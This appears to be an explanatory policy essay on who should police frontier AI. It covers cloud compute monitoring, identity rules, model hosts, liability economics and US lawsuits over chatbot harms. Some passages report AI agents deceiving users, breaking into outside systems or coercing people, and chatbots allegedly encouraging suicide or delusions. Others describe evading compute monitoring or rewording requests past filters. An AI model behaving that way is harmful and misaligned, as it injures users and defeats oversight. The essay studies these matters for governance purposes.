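- as a verifier, it would check customers' identities and whether developers had told regulators the truth;
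- as an enforcer, it would limit or withdraw computing power from a developer that broke the rules.

Large cloud companies already do much of the first job, because few customers would stay with one that lost their data. They also have most of the records for the second, because they need them for billing. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented, how they are connected and for how long. It can often measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues think a provider could usually use this information to distinguish training a large model from running a finished one, without looking at code or data.

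It would also allow the provider to estimate the size of a training run:

computing used = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. That looks a little high. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of the fastest version, the formula gives

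10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips.

Very few customers could rent either number, which is why the proposal would leave almost everyone else alone.

A developer might try to hide a large run by dividing it among several providers. Heim and colleagues answer that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies have enough chips. The developer could also disguise how its chips behave, but this would waste expensive computing time.

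This answer works only while dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, and fine-tuning an existing open-weight model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Heim and colleagues accept that better hardware and software may weaken their approach, and want other safeguards alongside it.

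The provider's records also reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. They don't show whether the training data included the genetic sequences of viruses, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it claims. To find out, the provider would need to see the customer's code and data, which it normally promises not to do. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will make this unnecessary. The customer's program would run in a sealed part of the chip, which could certify that a particular test had taken place and what the result was, while keeping everything else hidden. In 2024, nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. Even a perfect certificate would not show whether the test was a good one.

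Enforcement is technically the easiest job, since a provider can already switch off a customer's machines. Deciding when to do so is harder. Heim and colleagues want governments to write the rules, set up a channel between providers and regulators, and give developers a way to appeal. Without those rules, a provider would have to decide for itself whether a customer's model was too dangerous to run, based on the customer's electricity use and billing records.

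### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have reason to worry about this kind of supervision. A competitor could learn from a record of computing use when a developer started training its next model and how large it was. This is especially awkward when the cloud company is the competitor, as Google is for Anthropic. If providers pooled their records to catch training runs split between them, they would also share commercially sensitive information about their customers, which might break antitrust law.

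Governments might also misuse the records. Heim and colleagues point out that the US government used a foreign intelligence law in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. A foreign developer that distrusted either government could move its work elsewhere. Careless developers would have the strongest reason to move, so a country that acted alone might become unable to monitor the projects that most concerned it.

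Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a handful of corporations, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals. A provider could also keep its records to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. I find no such easy reply for

### The identity rule that never took effect

The United States came close to requiring some of these checks. In January 2021, an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose identity rules for cloud companies because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to AI training. The department's proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 29, 2024), would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreigners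 who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have restricted some customers' access, as the National Law Review explains.

The industry objected that the proposal was too broad and vague. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) argued that the definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope", and that companies could not tell what an adequate identity check would involve. ITIF, a Washington think tank, agreed with the goal but thought the measures would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The proposal also left a large gap because it did not cover American customers. An American planning an attack, or an American developer training a dangerous model, could have rented the same machines without these checks.

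President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The national emergency behind the older order continues until April 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the proposal keeps that part of its legal basis. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the proposal as not enacted.

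The US government has since adopted a different rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

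This rule brings in identity checks indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold is low, at 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. The fastest H100 chip scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them would reach the threshold, about a fiftieth of the 38,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

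The rule shows that the government will demand checks on cloud customers when it considers the matter urgent. But the rule selects customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, regardless of what they do with the chips, so a careful Chinese developer may lose access while a reckless American one is unaffected. The rule may also not last in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of it, because the bureau previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have settled the question.

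### Hosts and the models people have already copied

None of these controls works the same way for an open-weight model that somebody runs at home. Many developers publish such models on Hugging Face. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly hosts the code people use to run or modify these models.

A developer can "gate" a model on Hugging Face, so that people must log in, share their contact details and accept its terms before downloading it. The developer can also approve each person individually. Hugging Face and GitHub can remove files that break their rules, and they respond to copyright complaints. All of these measures work best before the first download, because anyone who has the file can pass it on.

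In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies or tools for getting them, but the model kept circulating. Requiring approval made the model slightly harder to get for a few days. It could do no more once a single approved person, or someone who got the files from one, shared them.

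Removal can also move a problem from one host to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in 2025. Hosts could reduce this by sharing the digital fingerprints of banned files, which would let them recognise exact copies. But a small change to a file gives it a different fingerprint, and people can share files directly without a host.

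Removing a model is still worthwhile for preventing harm to individuals. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the model no longer appears in a search, and each person who gives up may spare somebody. Removal offers much less protection against a weapon. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before the host removes it, and only one in 1,000 is willing to share it. An attacker then needs to find only one of those ten people to get a copy.

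A host that wanted to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to act before publication. It could hold back the most capable new models until an independent evaluator had tested them without their safeguards, since users can remove those safeguards themselves. This would delay only a small share of uploads. But developers that disliked the delay could publish the files on their own websites, so the check would mainly affect those that valued the host's audience.

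Cloud providers still have some control over how open-weight models are used. The largest of these models need several expensive chips, so many people who want to run one will rent the machines. The provider can forbid dangerous uses in its terms and close an account if it learns of one. But a person asking a private copy of a model about pathogens would use far too little computing power to be flagged by the scheme of Heim and colleagues, and the provider would ordinarily be unable to tell that person from any other small customer.

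### Microsoft's safety board with OpenAI

An investor or business partner might be able to stop a model's release. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before either company released them. In principle, the board was a stronger check than an app store's review, because its reviewers could learn about an unreleased model from the people who had built it.

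The best-known failure of the board's review process became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, but later confirmed to the newspaper that some small tests had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

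There is no sign that the Indian test caused serious harm. It is still worrying, because Microsoft, the partner that might have been expected to restrain OpenAI, went ahead with it. A joint board works only if both companies submit to it, and neither had an obvious reason to punish the other for a shortcut that helped both release a product sooner.

Microsoft's formal power over OpenAI's releases now looks weak. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's business. The terms dealt mainly with ownership, technology rights and cloud contracts. They included an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, but OpenAI still decides whether a model is safe to release. Microsoft can decline to sell a model on Azure, which would limit the model's reach without stopping OpenAI from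 offering it elsewhere.

### Earning money from the developers they might have to stop

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI gives it considerable influence but also exposes it to large losses. OpenAI agreed in the same deal to buy $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off over a safety concern, it would risk that income and probably reduce the value of its stake. Suspending a small deployer would cost Microsoft almost nothing by comparison, so a cloud company can be strict with small customers and still hesitate to act against the ones that could do the most damage.

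Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and both companies sell it computing power and offer its models to their customers. Google has a further conflict of interest because it also trains Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. It might overlook a danger in Claude to protect its investment, or exaggerate one to help Gemini. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google had made a decision about Claude for safety reasons.

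Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and to the cloud companies that serve them. In September 2026, it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, The Next Web reported. People who download models need chips to run them, so Nvidia has a financial reason to keep as many models as possible available. It would also suffer if a model from its own site contributed to a disaster, which may make it more careful. But the sales are certain while a disaster is unlikely in any given year, and the same imbalance tempts developers to rush.

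Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny of such pairs, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for cloud companies. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into several of these partnerships in January 2024.

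Separating the companies would not help with a developer that owns its data centres. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so no independent provider can check its records or switch the machines off. Heim and colleagues think a regulator may have to inspect such developers itself.

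## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Checking a developer costs money, whether a regulator, a cloud company or an app store does it. To decide who should take on such costs, economists who study law compare the price of each safeguard with the harm it would prevent. They then look for a legal rule that gives each company a reason to choose the worthwhile safeguards.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should be just and should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If the law makes the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for the harm, that party will prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff looked for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost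 of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. This test weighs against making an app store responsible, because the store can remove a chatbot cheaply but usually can't tell whether the chatbot is dangerous enough to justify removal.

### Which safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. (All the amounts in this example are invented.) The expected loss, which is the average over many such years, is

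$100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year.

The developer can test the model and filter requests, a cloud company can watch for repeated misuse, and an app store can review the app. The last two rows of the table assume that the developer's safeguards are already in place and that $20 million of expected loss remains.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected loss it prevents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
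| Developer safeguards | $20 million | 80% of $100 million = $80 million | $60 million |
| Cloud monitoring | $6 million | 50% of $20 million = $10 million | $4 million |
| App store review | $5 million | 2% of $20 million = $0.4 million | −$4.6 million |

The first two safeguards are worth paying for, but the third, store review, isn't. It would have to prevent 25% of the remaining loss to cover its cost, and it prevents only 2% because an attacker can use the chatbot's website instead.

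In this example, the public does best when two companies act, even though the term "least-cost avoider" suggests only one. On its own, cloud monitoring would prevent $50 million of expected loss for $6 million, or about $8 for each dollar spent, compared with $4 for the developer's safeguards. But a legislature that chose only the cloud company would leave another $50 million of expected loss, and the developer could remove $40 million of that for $20 million. Each safeguard should therefore be judged by whether it prevents more loss than it costs, given the others already in place.

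The result can differ for individual harm. Suppose chatbots do $500 million of harm to children each year, spread over thousands of families, and a store's age controls prevent 2% of it for $5 million. Those controls are worth having because they prevent $10 million of harm, even though they cost as much as the store's review in the first example and prevent the same small percentage.

### A developer that can't pay for the whole disaster

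Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay, so the company tends to ignore any harm beyond that. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Suppose the developer must pay for the disaster but has only $10 billion. Its expected liability is

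- without safeguards: $10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million a year;
- with safeguards: $10 billion × 0.0002 = $2 million a year.

The safeguards would prevent $80 million of expected harm, but the developer would spend $20 million on them to save itself only $8 million, so it doesn't adopt them. It would need at least $25 billion at stake to break even ($25 billion × 0.0008 = $20 million).

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so taking care would save the developer the full $10 million instead of $8 million, and the developer would need only $20 billion at stake. Shavell reached the same general conclusion, that a negligence rule works somewhat better when a company has limited means. But under negligence a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult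 when even the developers disagree about which safeguards are enough.

Shavell also found that companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause take up dangerous activities too readily, because other people bear part of the cost. They have little reason to buy full insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay for.

### Making a platform pay the rest

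If the law makes the cloud company pay the $90 billion that the developer can't, the cloud company's expected liability is $90 million a year with a careless developer and $18 million with a careful one. It therefore gains $72 million a year if the developer takes care. The safeguards cost the developer $20 million and save it $8 million, so it would need another $12 million to break even. The cloud company could cover that difference with a discount, or refuse to serve developers that don't have the safeguards.

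Lawyers call this kind of rule gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct" but might be able to prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. Lecture slides from QWAFAFEW (2017), a finance discussion group, reduce Kraakman's conditions to three:

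- directly punishing the wrongdoer doesn't deter enough;
- the market gives the gatekeeper too little reason to act;
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to deter the wrongdoer reliably and at low cost.

Whether the conditions hold depends on whom the gatekeeper is supposed to stop. The first condition, that penalties don't deter the wrongdoer, holds for a dangerous user, since someone planning mass murder may not care about prison. It holds for a developer only if the developer can't pay or expects to escape a penalty. The second condition, that the gatekeeper has too little reason to act on its own, probably holds for cloud companies, because they earn money from the developers they would have to turn away. The third condition, that the gatekeeper can stop the wrongdoer, is the hardest to meet. A cloud company may meet it, because it can cut off a developer that depends on its machines,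 but an app store has no similar power over a dangerous user.

Cloud companies and app stores also don't fully fit Kraakman's description, because they often benefit from the risky product. A cloud company with a large stake in a developer is more like a business partner than a neutral accountant. It is therefore fairer to ask the company to pay, but more dangerous to rely on its judgement.

Governments already make large companies supervise other businesses. In the United States, Facebook has to monitor how app developers protect privacy, and Citibank has to audit call centres for deceptive sales practices, according to *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2019). These examples show that such duties are workable, but checking whether a developer's biological safeguards work would be much harder for a cloud company than recognising a lie in a sales call is for a bank.

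Verification can work without being perfect. The developer in the example gains $12 million a year from being careless. If it would lose $100 million by being cut off, an audit that catches carelessness more than 12% of the time is enough to change its decision. The penalty in the race between two labs works the same way. But the developer has to believe the threat, and a cloud company may not want to lose its largest customer.

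### What happens when the assumptions change

Nobody knows the yearly probability of a disaster. The developer's safeguards in the example are worth their cost if that probability is at least 1 in 4,000. If the developer has already acted, cloud monitoring is worth its cost only at about 1 in 1,700 or higher, and app store review only at 1 in 80 or higher. Developer safeguards are therefore justified over a much wider range of estimates, but they would not be worth their cost if the true probability were 1 in 10,000.

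Some experts think the danger is far greater than in the example. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks an average 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Spread evenly over the five years, that is about 4.6% a year, or 46 times the example's figure. At that rate, app store review would prevent about $18 million of expected loss at a cost of $5 million.

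That estimate isn't a good enough reason to make app stores review chatbots for weapons risk. It covers every use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, including government programmes that have nothing to do with app stores, and it also counts intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

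The example assumes that cloud monitoring catches half of whatever the developer misses, but it may catch less if the two safeguards overlap. If both companies use similar filters, a request reworded to get past one will probably get past the other. Cloud monitoring has to remove at least 30% of the remaining loss to justify its $6 million cost, and a copy of the developer's filter might remove hardly any. Checking something the developer can't see, such as unusual traffic from a customer's machines, would probably remove more of the loss.

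Splitting damages between companies can weaken each company's reason to prevent harm. The Virginia Law Review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* compares several gatekeepers to people who jointly cause one injury, and suggests reforms that would make them cooperate. Suppose that, once the developer has acted, monitoring by the cloud company costs $6 million and prevents $10 million of expected loss. If the cloud company would have to pay only half the damages, monitoring would save it $5 million, so it wouldn't spend the $6 million. It would spend the money if it had to pay all the damages whenever it had failed to monitor.

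The assumption that the developer has only $10 billion is doubtful for the largest companies, some of which investors value at around $1 trillion. The judgment-proof developer in the example is more like a start-up than like OpenAI. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster, perhaps by selling new shares, so it would save $80 million in expected liability by spending $20 million. Its owners would also have another reason to be careful, because a disaster could destroy the rest of the company's value.

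But a company's high valuation would probably collapse just when victims needed the money, because it depends mostly on profits that investors expect in the future. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the remaining damages themselves. And a pandemic could cost far more than $100 billion. If the damage were $10 trillion, with the same yearly probability, safeguards that cut the risk by 80% would be worth $8 billion a year to the public but at most $800 million a year to a company with $1 trillion to lose.

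Even a company that can pay may expect to avoid paying, because victims would have to connect the disaster to a particular model. That might be impossible if the attacker used several. If the developer thinks its chance of having to pay is below one in four, the safeguards' expected saving is less than their $20 million cost.

Platform liability could also make platforms block too much. Suppose carrying the chatbot earns the cloud company $50 million a year in profit, while users gain $2 billion. If the company can verify the safeguards, it expects to pay $18 million in damages and keeps the chatbot. If it can't, it may assume the worst, expect to pay $90 million and drop the chatbot. The public loses $2 billion of benefits to avoid at most $100 million of expected harm. Small developers would suffer most, because a platform's profit from carrying their products might not cover the cost of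 an audit.

A legislature could reduce this problem by excusing any platform that had checked for a valid independent audit. The platform would then have less reason to block careful developers, but also little reason to ask whether the audit was any good.

### Insurance and other ways to make the developer pay attention

Compulsory insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem without giving a platform control over the developer. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $100 million for a careless developer and $20 million for a careful one. The developer would save $80 million on its premium by spending $20 million on safeguards.

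An insurance policy can change the developer's behaviour without covering the whole disaster. With $30 billion of cover, the safeguards would cut the premium from $30 million to $6 million, and the $24 million saved is still more than they cost. However, victims would not be compensated for losses above $30 billion.

An insurer, like a platform, has difficulty knowing whether a developer is careful. If it charges every developer the same premium, insurance removes even the weak reason developers had to take care. Few insurers could pay $100 billion after a disaster. The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, while limiting their total liability. Frontier developers could form a similar pool. Each would then have a financial reason to report a reckless member,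 but they might also agree on lenient standards.

A government could also require the safeguards directly. The expected fine would only need to exceed the $12 million the developer gains from carelessness, so a developer that couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe could still afford it. Regulators can inspect developers and fine them before anyone is hurt. But regulators have to know which safeguards to require, and an outdated list could make developers spend money on the wrong ones.

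The law could also require platforms to report danger without making them decide what to do about it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines such a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, who modelled it on rules against money laundering. A gatekeeper would have to report suspected wrongdoing by its clients to the regulator, but this duty wouldn't require it to stop the wrongdoing. Existing forms of liability would still apply. This approach seems suitable for a cloud company that notices something suspicious but can't interpret it. But it could give the regulator more reports than it can handle, because a company that fears punishment for staying silent will report almost anything.

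| Remedy | Why the developer would take care | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | It has at least $25 billion at stake | Willingness to exclude smaller developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Its premium falls by more than the safeguards cost | An insurer that can judge care and pay claims |
| Platform liability | The platform pays it to take care or threatens to cut it off | A platform that can judge care and will act against a large customer |
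| Direct requirement | Its expected fine exceeds $12 million | A regulator that knows which safeguards work |
| Duty to report suspicions | It is more likely to attract a regulator's attention | A regulator that can sort useful reports from the rest |

A direct requirement on developers looks like the best starting point for preventing catastrophic harm, because they do most of the prevention in the example and a fine can work even if they couldn't pay for the disaster. Insurance or cloud liability could then help with smaller developers and with compensating victims. All of these remedies require someone who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Paying for that expertise once, through independent auditors, would probably cost less than making every insurer, cloud company and app store acquire its own.

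### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues' responsibility ratings, which put developers and governments near the top, aren't based on this theory. Experts rated how responsible seven types of organization or person are for 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them.

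Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study groups as "governance actors", received similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 to 3, although experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

The results for infrastructure providers are less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe their responsibility as "comparatively low" but elsewhere include these companies among those with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The category also combines providers of computing power with providers of data, which have very different kinds of control. Some experts thought cloud companies had a lot of influence because they decide which models and safety tools to offer. One expert objected that holding them responsible would mean giving up privacy.

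Experts also considered infrastructure providers the least vulnerable to AI risks, giving them a median vulnerability rating of 2 out of 5 for most risks. If the experts are right, these companies have little reason of their own to prevent the harm. Under Kraakman's conditions, this would strengthen the case for a legal duty, as long as the companies could carry it out effectively.

None of the seven categories clearly includes app stores. An app store doesn't provide a model's computing power or data, and it usually doesn't build the product that uses the model. The definition of a governance actor includes organizations that create or enforce "guidelines" for the use of AI, which Apple and Google do in their stores. But the examples that Saeri and colleagues give are all public authorities or standards bodies, so it would be a mistake to apply that category's high ratings to Apple.

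These ratings fit the economic example fairly well, since both give the developer the largest role. But they don't show that developers are the least-cost avoiders, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask what any safeguard would cost or how well it would work. They also describe disagreement about responsibility as mostly about values. For example, an expert who gave developers a 5 because they created the danger would have no reason to change that rating if a cloud company found a cheaper safeguard.

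### Responsibility according to position

In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) divide responsibility according to what each company controls. They borrow three roles from criminology: a handler restrains the potential offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. Their allocation concerns AI agents that break rules without a person directing them to, so it doesn't cover someone who uses a chatbot to make a weapon.

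One proposal assigns prevention duties for eight types of behaviour. The developer, as the agent's handler, has the primary duty for five types, including breaking into outside systems and deceiving the user. It shares the duty for one more and has a secondary duty for the other two. A deployer or testing partner shares the primary duty when a single agent breaks into outside systems, because it controls the agent's environment. The person or company operating an agent has the primary duty if the agent tries to coerce people.

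Platforms share the duty to prevent three types of harm: break-ins by one agent, break-ins by a group, and coercion of people. The AI system has no duty because it doesn't control the conditions that led to its behaviour.

Lemieux and Abouzeid use "platform" unusually broadly, to include software registries, hosts such as GitHub, and the victim's own computer systems. They don't mention app stores. By their reasoning, an app store would have little responsibility for an agent running in a data centre, because the store doesn't control the agent, the target or the place where the agent operates.

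Lemieux and Abouzeid also identify cases where a platform or a victim could have intervened at the lowest cost. A software registry could have blocked a disposable email service, GitHub could have checked identities more carefully, and a public agency could have protected a test server. Lemieux and Abouzeid give no cost figures, but their claim is plausible because these are ordinary security measures.

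Lemieux and Abouzeid resist putting the cost on those platforms and victims, although Calabresi's basic test might seem to do so. They argue that being able to prevent another party's unauthorised conduct doesn't by itself create a duty to do so, and that any duty must also depend on proportionality, resources and an independent legal or contractual obligation. There is also an economic reason not to put the cost there. A registry can block one email service cheaply, but thousands of potential targets would each have to protect themselves against every new route an agent might find, while the developer could restrain the agent once for all of them.

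## What courts have decided about developers, partners and app stores

Lemieux and Abouzeid hold that being able to prevent a harm doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it. American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, ordinarily follows the same rule. Anyone who sues OpenAI or Apple therefore needs a legal reason why that company had to protect them. Since 2024, bereaved families, victims of violence and state governments have offered several such reasons in suits over chatbots. Judges have ruled on only some of these reasons, mostly before trial.

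### What a claimant has to prove

One approach is to argue that the chatbot is a defective product, which would make its maker strictly liable for injuries the defect causes. The claimant has to show that the chatbot counts as a product and that its design or warnings were defective. Courts mainly judge a design by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design was feasible and worth its cost.

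Product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its California filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A judge who accepted that description would probably end the strict liability claims. Companies resist having their chatbots treated as products because product liability is a well-developed body of law that some people would call "highly punitive", according to lecture slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

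A claimant can also sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care and was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Sen points out in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* that a harmful outcome doesn't automatically prove negligence.

Under either theory, the claimant must also show that the chatbot probably caused the injury. OpenAI disputes causation in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI answered that his "misuse" of ChatGPT was at least part of the cause, if anything could be said to have caused his death.

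### The two main defences

Even a claimant who can prove their case may lose if the company is immune. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but generally not Facebook.

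This fits a chatbot badly, because the user doesn't write the chatbot's answers. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and OpenAI's model generates every sentence. Ron Wyden, one of the senators who wrote to Apple about Grok, co-wrote Section 230 and has said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A legislator's later opinion doesn't bind a court, but the National Law Review article also describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed.

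The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, gives developers a better defence. Their best precedent is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 1991. Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, and lost. The court held that the information in a book isn't a product under strict liability law, and that a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right. It feared that people would be afraid to share ideas if they had to pay for every error.

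A chatbot's advice resembles the mushroom guide's. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and dismissed symptoms that could have been warnings, Sen reports. If courts treat ChatGPT like the guide, her parents may lose even if every allegation is true.

But Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas OpenAI trained the model that wrote the advice. A book also gives every reader the same text and can't respond to signs that one of them is ill. The judges in Winter distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. The decision also came from a federal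 court interpreting California law, so it doesn't bind the California state judges who are hearing many of the cases against OpenAI.

Speech that helps someone commit a crime has less First Amendment protection. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment didn't bar a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after a man followed it to murder three people. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. No AI developer would concede that, so Rice is of limited help to claimants.

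### What the Garcia ruling decided

The most detailed ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after spending months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

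Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained both about what the characters said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about how the company designed the app: it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made the characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a pedestrian or motorist hit by a Lyft driver could sue over an app that had allegedly distracted the driver. Summaries of the order differ on whether she held that a chatbot is a product.

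That distinction is not entirely clear, since Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations would not have been possible without the alleged design defects. A plaintiff could describe almost any dangerous answer this way, as the result of a missing filter instead of a bad sentence. If other courts accept that argument, the exception for ideas will protect developers very little.

Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought it had not explained how they were alike. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, but left the question open. *Judge* (2025), a news summary from Mealey's, reported that she had found that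 the output was not protected speech and that Google's involvement was enough to make it liable. Both claims are wrong, because she decided only that the case could continue.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida law may require someone to prevent a suicide if, for example, they have custody of the person, but the companies never had custody of Garcia's son. Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger when they released the app. This part of the ruling is the most relevant to larger harms, because a developer that publishes its assessments of a model's dangers will find it hard to argue that those dangers were unforeseeable.

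Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The order doesn't discuss Section 230. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app caused her son's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that an early win like this may give plaintiffs false hope. They still have to prove at trial what a judge assumed in their favour.

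### The suits against OpenAI

Most private suits against OpenAI are still at an early stage. As of early December 2026, the table lists the latest reported step in each of the main groups of cases.

| Case | Main allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and related California cases | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | A court order to handle the cases together |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | ChatGPT fed the delusions of the son who killed her | Joined the related California cases |
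| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, her son | The same delusions led to his suicide | A federal judge let the suit continue |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped the accused gunman | OpenAI's request to dismiss the amended suits |
| Florida, Texas and eight other states | OpenAI misled consumers about safety | Complaints filed |

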